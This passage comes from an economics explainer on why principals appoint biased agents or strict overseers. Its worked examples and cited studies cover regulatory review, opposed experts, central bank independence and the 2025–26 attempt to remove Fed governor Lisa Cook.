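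The agency's own bias also helps the public in this example. An unbiased agency facing the same reviewer needs a quality of only 0.25, so it stops there, and an agency that agrees with the reviewer doesn't need to make any effort.

In the last row, the reviewer is so hostile that winning approval would take more effort than the rule is worth to the agency. The agency gives up, and the public loses the benefit that a slightly less biased reviewer would have brought. The same would happen if the reviewer struck down the agency's rules regardless of their quality, or couldn't tell good work from bad. Opposed biases help only if better work improves the agency's chances of approval.

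### A zealous agency under central review

Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, argue that principals appoint biased agencies because such agencies put more effort into gathering information, and that principals use central review to limit the damage the bias does. In the United States, an office that reports to the president carries out this review for major regulations before they take effect.

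Suppose a ban on a chemical would cost the public 4. There is a 20% chance that the chemical is dangerous and a ban would prevent 10 of harm, a 40% chance that it is mildly harmful and a ban would prevent 3, and a 40% chance that it is harmless. A study would show which is true, but it would take the agency's staff 1.4 of effort, which the public doesn't count. A zealous agency counts prevented harm double.

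| Agency | Does it study the chemical? | When is there a ban? | Public's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's aims | No | Never | 0 |
| Zealous, no review | Yes | Dangerous or mildly harmful | 0.8 |
| Zealous, with review by an ally of the public | Yes | Dangerous only | 1.2 |

The agency with the public's aims won't ban the chemical without a study, because a ban would prevent only 3.2 of harm on average. It won't do the study either. A study would lead to a worthwhile ban one time in five, for a gain of 6, so the average gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than the cost of the effort. The zealous agency cares enough to do the study, but it then bans the chemical even when the harm is only mild.

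Review stops the bad ban and gives the agency a stronger reason to study the chemical. Without review, the zealous agency could ban the chemical without evidence, so the study is worth only 1.6 to it. With review, it needs evidence to get a ban, so the study is worth 3.2. The public could therefore get the agency to do an even more expensive study.

In this example the reviewer works best without skew. Suppose she counted the cost of bans triple, as someone close to the industry might. She would block the ban even when the chemical was dangerous, because she would see a cost of 12 against a benefit of 10. The agency would then have no reason to study anything, and the public's payoff would return to 0. Effort could win over Turner's hostile reviewer in the earlier example, but here the agency can only discover how harmful the chemical is, not make a ban more useful.

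### Who will find out the most?

Bias can encourage people to investigate even when they care about the result no more than the principal does. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president who must choose a minister to decide between two policies. All the candidates want the right policy but disagree about which one it probably is.

Suppose the president is 80% sure that the first policy is right, the right choice is worth 1 to everyone, and finding out for certain takes effort that the minister values at 0.3. A minister who is also 80% sure expects to gain only 0.2 by checking, so he doesn't. A minister who thinks the chances are even expects to gain 0.5, so he checks and always picks the right policy, which is better for the president than the 80% chance she expects from the minister who agrees with her.

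In this example a minister learns either everything or nothing. Ilinov and colleagues find that when ministers can choose what kind of evidence to look for, one whose beliefs differ from the president's also makes somewhat biased decisions. The best choice is then someone who leans the same way as the president but is less sure. In their model, appointing him works as well as paying a minister according to the policy he picks, and usually better than limiting a minister's options. But the president must know what each candidate believes, and a candidate who wants the job has a reason to appear undecided.

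Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, find that a principal can benefit when the agent's aims differ slightly from the principal's. Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the one they want. An agent who shares the principal's aims and learns nothing would choose 0.5. If the principal forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an ignorant agent will choose 0.4 or 0.6 instead. This raises his expected loss by 0.01, which gives him more reason to learn the right decision, but it raises the principal's expected loss by 0.01 too.

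Now suppose the agent wants every decision to be 0.02 higher than the principal does. The principal moves the forbidden range to between 0.42 and 0.62. An ignorant agent would like 0.52, so he still loses 0.01 at either end, and his incentive to investigate is unchanged. If he picks 0.42 when indifferent, as Ball and Gao assume he would, he is 0.08 from the principal's best guess of 0.5, and the principal loses 0.0064 instead of 0.01. When the agent learns the right decision, his bias increases the principal's loss by 0.0004 on average. She is therefore better off with the biased agent unless he learns the right decision more than nine times in ten.

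The gain is small, and Ball and Gao prove it only when the bias is small and the cost of effort rises in certain ways. The principal must also keep her ban in place when the agent has learned nothing, even though both of them would then prefer a banned decision. She must therefore be able to commit to the ban or have someone else enforce it.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

If one biased investigator can be useful, two with opposite biases may be better. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask why courts and political systems rely on people who argue for one side when a neutral investigator could look into both. Their answer depends on paying investigators according to the decision that follows rather than the evidence they find.

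Suppose a city can widen a road, close it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence in favour of widening costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and the same is true of evidence for closing. If the city sees evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it leaves the road alone.

The city could pay a neutral investigator a bonus if the road changes. If she looks into one side, the chance of a change is 40%. If she looks into both, the chance is only 48%, because what she finds on one side often cancels what she found on the other. Each search costs her 1, and the second raises her chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 to cover the cost of the second search. The city then pays 12.5 × 0.48 = 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total.

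Instead, the city could hire two advocates and pay each a bonus if it makes the change she argues for. An advocate gets the bonus if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A bonus of about 4.17 is enough to make her search, and the city pays each advocate 1 on average. The neutral investigator costs three times as much as the two advocates together, because evidence she finds for one side can cancel evidence she finds for the other and lose her the bonus. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no bonus of this kind would make the neutral investigator look into both sides.

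The advantage disappears if the city can pay for evidence directly. If it paid 2.5 for each piece, a neutral investigator would search both sides for an average payment of 2, the same as for the advocates. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument therefore fits cases where outsiders can see the decision but can't easily judge how good the investigation was.

Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. In the example this does no harm, because the opponent is looking for that evidence. Hiding it matters if one side can't search. If only the advocate for widening searched, the city would widen the road whenever she found supporting evidence, even though in 40% of those cases a search by the other side would have found equally good evidence for closing it.

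Advocates also may not always find out more. In a model by Che and Kartik, an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder to gather evidence because he needs to persuade her. But Ilinov and colleagues point out that this adviser can choose only how hard to look. They think that if he could also choose what to look for, he would probably gather different information than an ally would, selected to persuade her, rather than more information.

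### Why two opposed experts reveal more

Sometimes the experts already know the answer, but the principal can't check what they tell her. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who hears from one expert and then from a second who has heard the first. Proposals to have AI advisers argue opposite sides rest on similar reasoning.

Suppose a department wants a budget 1 unit above the right level and a finance ministry wants it 1 unit below. Both know the right level, but the cabinet doesn't. Each loses 1 for every unit between the final budget and the one it wants. If the cabinet listened only to the department and believed it, the department would ask for 1 unit too much.

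Suppose instead that the cabinet follows a rule. The department requests a budget, and the cabinet grants it if the ministry endorses it. If the ministry objects, it must name a figure at least 2 lower, and the cabinet grants that. The right budget in this table is 10, so the department wants 11 and the ministry wants 9.

| Department's request | Ministry's response | Final budget | Department's loss |
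|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Endorses | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | Endorses | 10 | 1 |
| 10.5 | Names 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 11 | Names 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 13 | Names 9 | 9 | 2 |

When the department asks for 10, the ministry's best alternative is 8, which is as far from its preferred 9 as 10 is, so it may as well endorse the request. If the department exaggerates, the ministry prefers to object, and the department ends up with less than if it had been honest. The minimum cut of 2 removes the ministry's reason to object to an honest request. Without it, the ministry would object every time and name 9.

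A second expert who shares the department's bias would not help, because he would also want 11 and would endorse a request for it. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting a second expert biased in the same direction never helps, while consulting one biased in the opposite direction always does.

Even experts with opposed biases don't reveal everything if each speaks only once. In the example, the problem occurs at the bottom of the range. If the right budget is 0 and the department asks for 1, the ministry could counter only by naming −1 or less, which isn't possible, so the department's exaggeration succeeds. The more biased the ministry is, the larger the minimum cut has to be, and the more budgets have this problem. Krishna and Morgan show that letting the first expert reply can sometimes get the experts to reveal everything.

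The cabinet here follows its rule faithfully, whereas the decision-maker in Krishna and Morgan's model is free to do whatever seems best after hearing the experts. Both versions require the experts to know the same facts and not to make deals with each other. If the experts honestly disagree about the facts, a small mistake by one can cause a larger error in the budget. Suppose the right budget is 10 and the department asks for exactly that, but the ministry mistakenly believes the right level is 9.5. It then wants 8.5, so it objects and names 8. The budget ends up 2 too low, although the ministry's estimate was off by only 0.5.

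## What if the agent doubts the overseer's strictness, or the overseer can be overruled?

In most of the examples so far, the agent knows what the overseer wants, and nobody stops the overseer from acting on it. Both conditions matter because the overseer's bias works mainly by changing what the agent expects.

### A strict ministry that nobody believes in

In the budget example with the ministry acting last, the department pushes by 0.4 if it expects a ministry with no skew, and not at all if it expects a fully strict one. Suppose the public appoints a fully strict ministry but the department believes it has no skew. The department pushes by 0.4, the ministry cancels all of it, and the public loses 0.4² = 0.16 from the disruption of the cut. That is twice the 0.08 it loses under a ministry with no skew. If the department had believed the ministry was fully strict, the public would have lost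 nothing.

A department that is merely unsure ends up in between.

| Chance the department gives to full strictness | Its push | Public's loss if the ministry is fully strict | Public's loss if the ministry has no skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ¼ | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| ½ | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strict ministry serves the public better than one that everybody knows to be an ally, once the department thinks there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the ministry is strict. All the benefit comes from the department's belief, because for any given push, the public does better if the ministry turns out to have no skew.

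The public may still gain from a strict ministry that starts with no reputation. If one full cut convinces the department, the public loses an extra 0.08 in the first year and saves 0.08 in every later year. But one cut may not convince the department, because a ministry with no skew would have the same reason to make it if it looked ahead.

Central banks face a similar problem. In the earlier monetary example without shocks, suppose society appoints a banker who puts half as much weight on output as society does, but wage setters expect the old inflation rate of 1. She sets inflation at 0.67, and output falls to −0.33. Society's loss is 2.22, compared with 2 under a banker who shares society's weight and 1.25 if wage setters had known her weight. Beetsma and Jensen also found that uncertainty about the banker's preferences makes the economy more variable after shocks, even when society combines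 the best contract with the best target.

### When nobody can see the appointment

If the department can't see whom the public appoints, the public has a reason to announce a strict ministry and quietly install an ally. The department can work this out, so it has little reason to believe the announcement. More generally, Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that if a player hires a representative on a secret contract that serves no other purpose, the game has the same Nash equilibria as it would without one.

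Bagwell (1995) went further, arguing in *Commitment and Observability in Games* that a very small chance of misreading the first move can destroy the advantage of moving first. In the earlier example of two firms, firm 1 earned 18 by producing 6 before firm 2 replied with 3. But suppose firm 2 sees only a slightly unreliable report of firm 1's output. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 produces 6, it will treat a report of 4.5 as an error and still produce 3. Firm 1 would then earn 20.25 by producing 4.5, so it won't produce 6, and firm 2 would be wrong to be certain that it will. If neither firm randomises, the only possible outcome is that each produces 4, as if they had moved at the same time.

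This result doesn't hold in every equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found another equilibrium in which the players randomise. Firm 2 can't be certain of firm 1's output in advance, so it pays attention to the report. When the report is nearly always right, the outcome is close to the one in which firm 1 leads.

Even an unseen appointment can affect the outcome when the overseer acts last. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) showed this for take-it-or-leave-it bargaining, and *Strategic Delegation by Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2004) extended the result to a much wider class of games. In the bargaining case, a buyer who expects the seller's representative to refuse low offers makes a high one. The seller loses nothing by having hired such a representative, because no low offer arrives.

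A small chance of discovery makes this more robust. Suppose the public must choose either an ally or a fully strict ministry, and the department may find out which before it decides how hard to push. If the department expects strictness unless it finds out otherwise, a secret ally gains the public nothing, because there is no push to cut, and lowers the public's payoff by 0.08 if the department finds out. The public therefore appoints the strict ministry, however small the chance of discovery. If the department instead expects an ally, the public should choose a strict ministry only if the chance of discovery is above one half. Either belief can therefore hold under the same institutions, and a principal who wants the better one should make the appointment and the overseer's record as visible as possible.

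### Overruling the overseer

Visible strictness doesn't help if the department expects the public to overrule the ministry. Once the department has pushed by *p*, the public loses *p*² under a fully strict ministry but only *p*²/2 under an unskewed response, so it will overrule the ministry if it can do so without penalty. The department expects this and pushes by 0.4. The public then loses 0.08, the same as if it had appointed an ally.

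Walsh's contract met the same objection earlier. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise. He also doubted that the bank needed a contract. In his view, nothing forces a central bank to give in to the temptation to inflate, and it can respond to booms and slumps while keeping average inflation low.

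Walsh's answer, that institutions are harder to change than policies, suggests that the outcome depends on the cost of changing them. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, added that cost to the model and found that it has two opposite effects. In a small version based on the earlier monetary example without shocks, the government appoints a banker whose instructions would produce zero inflation. After wages are set, the government can change the instructions to produce inflation of π, at a cost of ψπ².

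| Cost of changing instructions (ψ) | Inflation if nobody trusts the government | Gain this year from breaking a trusted promise | Extra loss in each later year | Weight the government must put on next year to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

If nobody trusts the government, a higher cost of changing the banker's instructions lowers inflation but never brings it to zero. If people trust the government until it breaks its word, a higher cost makes zero inflation harder to sustain. It reduces the gain from cheating, but it also makes the following years of distrust less painful, and in this example the second effect is larger. A government that values next year's losses at 0.35 of this year's would keep its promise if it could change the instructions for free, but break it if the cost, ψ,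 were 1. Jensen concluded that delegation makes the ideal policy less credible unless changing the banker costs nothing, in which case its credibility is unchanged.

*Delegation of Monetary Policy* replies that a government can do better by announcing one incentive scheme and putting another into effect. In the example with ψ = 1, suppose the government always announces instructions that would produce inflation of −0.3 and then switches to ones that produce zero. The switch causes a loss of 0.09 a year, but any further rise in inflation now adds a larger loss. The promise holds if the government puts a weight of 0.28 on next year, which is less than it needs without delegation. It is hard to imagine a real government announcing instructions every year that everyone knows it will replace.

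A more practical reply is that people have less reason to overrule an overseer who can adapt. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) assumes that a government can reverse an appointment as easily as a policy. Under that assumption, McCallum is right if the best policy is always the same, but delegation makes the government's promise more credible if the best policy depends on later events.

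The earlier example of a bad year, with a shock of −1.5, suggests why. After the shock, society would gain 3.1 by repealing a law that required zero inflation, but only 0.5 by overruling a banker who puts half as much weight on output as society does, because she would already have allowed some of the inflation society wants. If either step also brought society a loss of 1, it would repeal the law but not overrule the banker.

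### How costly should it be to overrule her?

Fully protecting a strict central banker from being overruled also has a drawback, because she responds too little to an extreme shock. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Lohmann proposed that the government keep the power to overrule or dismiss her, but suffer a loss if it does. The loss deters the government from interfering in ordinary years, while the threat of being overruled makes her respond more strongly when a shock is extreme.

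Suppose society loses 0.5 if it overrules the banker with half of society's weight. After the shock of −1.5, society has nothing to gain by overruling her. After a shock of −4.5, she would otherwise choose inflation of 2, but society would prefer 3 and would gain 2 by overruling her. She therefore raises inflation to 2.5, where society's gain from overruling her would only equal the 0.5 it would lose, so it leaves her alone. If such shocks are rare, wage setters hardly change their forecasts, and society keeps almost all the benefit of her strictness.

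In Lohmann's argument, the extreme shocks come from nature, but an override is riskier when the agent can create the extreme case itself. In the budget example, suppose the public can overrule a fully strict ministry, at some loss to itself, and make the unskewed cut. The table compares a ministry that never softens its cut with one that, like Lohmann's banker, softens it just enough to avoid being overruled.

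| Cost of overruling | Public's loss if the ministry never bends | Public's loss if the ministry bends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

If overruling the stubborn ministry costs the public 0.2, the public does so only when the department's push exceeds 0.63. The department therefore pushes slightly harder than that to get the ministry overruled. It keeps half the push, and the public loses 0.40, more than it would lose with no ministry. The department gives up this tactic only if overruling costs at least 0.32.

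A ministry that makes concessions removes this opportunity. The department still gains something from a very large push, but much less than if the public took over, and it prefers not to push when the cost is above about 0.03. So a moderate obstacle to overruling can be worse than none if the overseer is rigid, but nearly as good as complete protection if she makes concessions at the right moment.

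Sometimes the overseer is tempted to abandon a threat. Camous and Matveev (2019), in *Sharing Commitment?*, study a central bank that announces a rule, watches the treasury act, and can then drop the rule at a cost. They treat a rule as more credible if a smaller cost is enough to keep the bank from dropping it. A strict banker makes a fixed inflation target more credible. But if the rule threatens to offset the treasury's misbehaviour by moving inflation away from its target, a banker who is too strict makes the rule less credible, because she finds the threat too painful to carry out.

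They also find that the rule with the threat usually needs less commitment than the fixed target, especially when public debt is high. High debt tempts the bank to inflate it away, so the fixed target is hard to defend just when the treasury is most likely to challenge it.

### When the overseer and the agent make a deal

An agent who can't deter, deceive or outlast the overseer may try to bribe her. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) modelled a supervisor who sees evidence about an agent that the principal can't see. She can't forge evidence, but she can hide it in return for a favour. Tirole asked which contracts would leave the supervisor and agent with no deal worth making.

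Suppose a department needs 100 in a hard year and 90 in an easy one, and only the finance ministry can find proof that a year was easy. If the ministry hides the proof, the department keeps the extra 10, so it would offer the ministry favours worth up to 10 to hide it. The public must then pay the ministry at least 10 to reveal the proof, so it saves nothing.

Preventing the deal costs less if favours are worth less to the official who receives them than they cost the department, as may be true of a promise of a future job or of support in another dispute. If half the value is lost, a reward of 5 is enough, and the public saves 5 whenever the ministry hands over proof. The public can also leave the department with less to offer. For example, if it allows the department only 96 in a hard year and accepts worse service, the department keeps only 6 in an easy year.

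Apart from any deterrent effect, the overseer's bias helps here by making the overseer harder to buy off. If the ministry dislikes waste so much that it would want favours worth 4 to hide the proof, the public only has to add a reward of 1 to beat an offer worth 5. But an overseer with strong views about one thing may be easy to win over with favours on another, and a small, stable group of officials who deal with each other every year has many favours to trade.

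### Pressure on central banks and the case of Lisa Cook

Governments usually influence central bankers more openly, by choosing and replacing them. Economists found that after politically motivated changes of governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth picked up for a while. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor held unorthodox views, which fits the idea that expectations depend on what people think the banker wants. But governments don't time these changes at random, so other events may explain part of the pattern.

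In the United States, the president nominates the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for staggered 14-year terms and can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies the allegations and calls them a pretext for removing someone who wouldn't give in to pressure over interest rates. No president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the Fed in 1913.

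The Supreme Court blocked Cook's dismissal by five votes to four on 29 June 2026 (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Trump hadn't given her the procedural protections the law requires. He added that letting Trump remove her without notice or judicial review would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in AP, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The same day, the court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will.

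The two rulings made most American regulators very easy to overrule but kept some protection for the Fed. It's still unclear how strong that protection is, because the court didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook amount to cause, and it said in a footnote that Trump could try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond.

He did so in October. A memorandum of 7 October set up a closed hearing of at most four hours before a White House committee, according to bdnews24's *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026). One of the committee's three members is Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser. He had already said there was cause to fire Cook, as *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case*, a critical piece in the newsletter The UnPopulist, pointed out. Trump had also complained to reporters that she was "an automatic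 no vote" on lowering rates.

The White House postponed the hearing from early November to 14 December (National Law Review, *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*). In mid-November Cook declined to take part, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). She was still in office in early December. If the courts accept this kind of hearing as sufficient, a president will need to do little more than hold one to remove a governor.

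Replacing the chair at the end of a term is easier still. Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, and Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, replaced him. Powell stayed on as a governor. Although Warsh had a record of favouring higher rates, Trump predicted that rates would fall "very quickly", according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). The Fed instead left rates unchanged at Warsh's first meeting in June, raised them in September, and held them at 3.75–4% in October.

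By early December, inflation was 3.7%, according to one report, against the Fed's target of 2%. Observers expected another interest rate rise on 8–9 December, but Trump was still calling for cuts. He had said that Warsh should have voted against the September rise, and the two had spoken several times since May, in calls missing from the Fed's published calendars, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). So far the pressure hasn't produced the cuts Trump wanted, though nobody can observe what the Fed would have done without it.

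Lohmann's override works because whoever holds it shares society's aims and uses it only after extreme shocks. Someone could defend Trump's pressure on those grounds, since the war with Iran has pushed up energy costs and a strict central bank tends to protect output too little after such a shock. But Trump was demanding lower rates before the war, and he still wanted them at 1% or less after a run of six cuts that ended in December 2025. A president who wants lower rates in most circumstances has a bias of his own, and making it easier for him to remove governors would bring back the temptation that a strict central bank is there to resist.

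## What do central-bank data and laboratory experiments show?

Economists have compared central banks across countries for more than thirty years, mostly to find out whether independent banks deliver lower inflation. A bank is independent if it can set policy without government interference. Rogoff's argument is about strict banks, but a bank can be independent without being strict. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, repeats the economist Charles Goodhart's example of Russia's central bank, which was independent of the executive but had no mandate to keep prices stable.

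A strict bank also isn't much use if it has to take orders. *What Really Matters* (De Haan and Kooi, 1997) describes a model by Eijffinger and Hoeberichts in which policy follows a weighted average of the bank's and the government's aims. The table applies this model to the earlier monetary example, where inflation averages 1 if the banker shares society's aims. Counting inflation double is equivalent to giving output half of society's weight.

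| How much the banker counts inflation | Bank's share of control | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Double | None | 1 |
| Double | Half | 0.67 |
| Double | Full | 0.5 |
| Triple | Half | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same inflation, so a country's inflation rate can't show whether its bank is very strict or very independent.

### Independent banks and low inflation

In the best-known comparison, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers scored the independence of central banks in sixteen rich countries by averaging two earlier indices. Countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower and less variable inflation. But there was little sign that independence affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

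With only sixteen countries, a few exceptions matter. Cargill (1996), in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank*, argued that the inflation records of Japan and the United States contradict the pattern and that the correlation isn't robust. De Haan and Kooi objected to an earlier version of his argument because it used only one index of independence, when several exist and they differ a lot. In their view, the link survives when researchers account for factors such as trade openness and budget deficits.

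Exchange rates are a more serious complication. Until the early 1970s, most rich countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, which left their central banks little room to choose an inflation rate, regardless of their legal independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that some of the estimates mix those years with later ones. It also suggests that independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the underlying one.

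### Who wanted the independent bank?

Posen argued that a strong financial lobby gives a country both an independent central bank and low inflation. Bringing inflation down usually puts people out of work, so a government will be tempted to overrule a central bank that tries. A law can't prevent this by itself, since governments can change laws. The bank also needs powerful supporters, and bankers dislike inflation, know the subject and have regular access to officials.

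He had no direct measure of how much each country's bankers opposed inflation, so he built an index from four features that should make their opposition stronger or more effective. A country scores higher if its banks can also deal in securities or insurance, if someone other than the central bank supervises them, if it is a federation, and if its legislature has few parties.

Posen applied the index to seventeen rich countries, decade by decade, from 1950 to 1989. A difference of one standard deviation in the index went with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower and a noticeably more independent central bank. Once he accounted for the index, independence no longer predicted lower inflation. He found similar results in a wider group of 32 countries, including developing ones.

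This damages the simple reading of Alesina and Summers, but the index is a rough measure of what bankers want. Its parts also predicted different things. Countries whose banks could combine several businesses had more independent central banks but hardly any less inflation, while separate supervision went with lower inflation but had no clear link to independence. If one lobby were producing both independence and low inflation, the same features should probably have predicted both. Federations may also have low inflation for reasons unrelated to bankers.

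Posen's broader point is more convincing. Critics of Walsh's contract asked what would stop a government from abandoning it. Posen's answer is a group that would lose from the change and has the power to resist it. A country that copies another's central-bank law but lacks such a group may not get the same results.

### Following countries through reforms

Because many countries changed their central-bank laws, later researchers could also compare a country's inflation before and after a reform, which removes the effect of anything about the country that stays the same. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, none of 21 advanced economies had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, while 13 of 26 had one in 2003.

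The most extensive recent study of this kind is *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025). It uses Romelli's index of central-bank independence, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers 155 countries. The index is based on 42 questions about central-bank law in six areas, such as how the governor is appointed and whether the bank may lend to the government (Romelli, 2025, slides also titled *Long run inflation*). The researchers counted 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it between 1972 and 2023.

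In estimates covering 134 countries, a rise in the index of central-bank independence from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered long-run annual inflation by about 7.6 percentage points. The fall was about 3.7 points in advanced economies and 10.2 in developing ones. A little over a third of the effect came in the first year, and nearly all of it within ten years. The estimates relate inflation to the previous year's independence and take into account inflation over the past four years, the state of the economy, public debt and several other factors.

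The rise of 0.5 behind these figures is much larger than most countries have made, since the average score went up by only 0.2 in fifty years. The calculation also seems to contain a slip. Applying Athanasopoulos and colleagues' formula to their own estimates gives the same 3.7 points for advanced economies, but about 9 for all countries and 13 for developing ones. Much of the effect also comes from a few extreme cases. When they left out years with inflation above 50%, only about 3% of the observations, the estimated long-run effect fell by more than half, though it didn't disappear.

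Reforms aren't random either. A government that has decided to end high inflation may reform the central bank and cut its budget deficit at the same time. The researchers therefore also estimated the effects using only the part of each country's central-bank independence that they could predict from its past level, the laws of neighbouring countries, and whether the country had recently been in an IMF programme. The effects were at least as large. But IMF programmes usually require smaller deficits, which can lower inflation by themselves, so this method doesn't fully isolate the effect of independence.

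The evidence for advanced economies is weaker. A study of 37 of them, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), found that inflation since the 1980s depended on the general quality of a country's institutions and central-bank independence made no significant difference. Later in that period, most of these countries had fairly independent central banks, so there was less variation to study. The result also fits Posen's suspicion that something else produces both good central banks and low inflation.

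Other researchers have estimated that an average-sized reform raises a central bank's credibility by 6% after ten years, according to an ECB blog reported in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). But they measured credibility by how close inflation stayed to the bank's target. That reflects how well the bank controls inflation, which may differ considerably from what the public believes about the bank.

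Together, these studies make it likely that independence lowers inflation, especially in countries where it was already high. They provide much less evidence about strictness, because one of the six areas in Romelli's index is the bank's legal objectives. A country scores higher if its law puts price stability first, so the score rises whether a reform makes the bank stricter or more independent.

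### Separating strictness from independence

De Haan and Kooi split two older indices into their components to see which ones mattered. They used the bank's legal objectives as a measure of strictness. In one index, for example, a bank gets the top score if price stability is its main or only goal and it has the final word in a conflict with the government, and the lowest if its stated goals omit price stability. They sorted the remaining questions into three groups, covering who appoints the bank's leaders, whether the bank must finance the government, and whether it can choose its own policy (instrument independence).

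De Haan and Kooi compared inflation in 21 industrial countries in 1972–79 and 1980–89. Only instrument independence had a reliable link with lower inflation. One index measured it by three legal provisions, each associated with inflation about 2.6 percentage points lower. In the same index, a legal duty to pursue stable money was associated with inflation about 3.5 points lower, but that link disappeared when they controlled for instrument independence.

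That result is less decisive than it looks, because in this index the countries with strict mandates were nearly always the ones with instrument independence, so the data can hardly separate their effects. The other index, where the overlap was small, gives a fairer test, and it also shows no significant link between strictness and inflation.

This doesn't refute Rogoff, for two reasons. First, Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's model implies that strictness matters only as far as the bank is free to act on it, so the test should be whether strict mandates lower inflation in countries with independent banks. De Haan and Kooi's comparisons add the effects of strictness and independence without letting one depend on the other. Second, a mandate isn't the same as a banker's preferences. Rogoff imagined choosing a person, but de Haan and Kooi point out that candidates' preferences are hard to know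 and may change once they have the job.

In *A Simple Empirical Measure of Central Banks' Conservatism* (2014), Levieuge and Lucotte instead inferred strictness from how much inflation varies compared with output. This could work because, in the small monetary model, a banker with weight λB on output lets inflation move by λB for every unit that output moves after a supply shock. If inflation varies half as much as output, λB must be 0.5.

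The method has the advantage of measuring a bank's behavior instead of its charter. But it assumes that all shocks are supply shocks. A run of demand shocks, which push inflation and output in the same direction, would change the ratio even if the banker's preferences stayed the same.

Votes on interest rates are another possible measure, with a similar weakness. A committee member may vote for higher rates because she dislikes inflation more than her colleagues do, or because she expects it to be higher than they do. A researcher needs to know her forecast as well as her vote to tell which.

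### Does output vary more under strict banks?

Rogoff's model predicts that a stricter banker makes output less stable. In the earlier example, halving the banker's weight on output makes output vary by a third more. An effect that large ought to be visible, but neither Alesina and Summers nor de Haan and Kooi found it. In de Haan and Kooi's data, economic growth varied about as much under banks with strict mandates as under others.

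Alesina and Gatti offered one explanation in 1995, which de Haan and Kooi summarise. If two parties with different views on inflation take turns in office, nobody knows before an election what policy will follow, and this uncertainty makes output vary. An independent bank removes this uncertainty, which may offset the extra variation in output that the bank's strictness causes.

Comparing countries is also difficult because Rogoff's argument implies that a country with larger shocks should choose a less strict banker. The table applies the earlier example to three hypothetical countries, each of which has chosen the best banker for its own shocks.

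| Variance of shocks | Best weight on output | Standard deviation of output with that banker | With a banker who has society's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 3.375 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 2.29 | 2.00 |

In each of the three countries, the strict banker makes output less stable than it would otherwise be. But the country with the strictest banker also has the smallest shocks, so its output is the most stable. Someone who compared the three would wrongly conclude that strictness steadies the economy. Real governments surely don't choose this carefully, but even a weak tendency to appoint stricter bankers where shocks are smaller could hide the loss of stability that Rogoff predicted.

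A measure like Levieuge and Lucotte's can't settle the question, because it uses the variability of output to identify strict banks. A fair test would need a measure of strictness that doesn't depend on output, and a way to compare countries that faced similar shocks.

The clearest sign of a drawback comes from periods when central banks were bringing inflation down. If people believe a strict bank, they should expect lower inflation and accept smaller wage rises, so fewer of them should lose their jobs. But Posen cites three studies from the mid-1990s, including one of his own, which suggest that countries with independent central banks lose more jobs when they lower inflation. This would happen if wage setters didn't yet believe that the banker was strict, as in the earlier example, but it may also happen because a bank known to be strict pushes inflation down harder.

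### Do strict banks restrain government borrowing?

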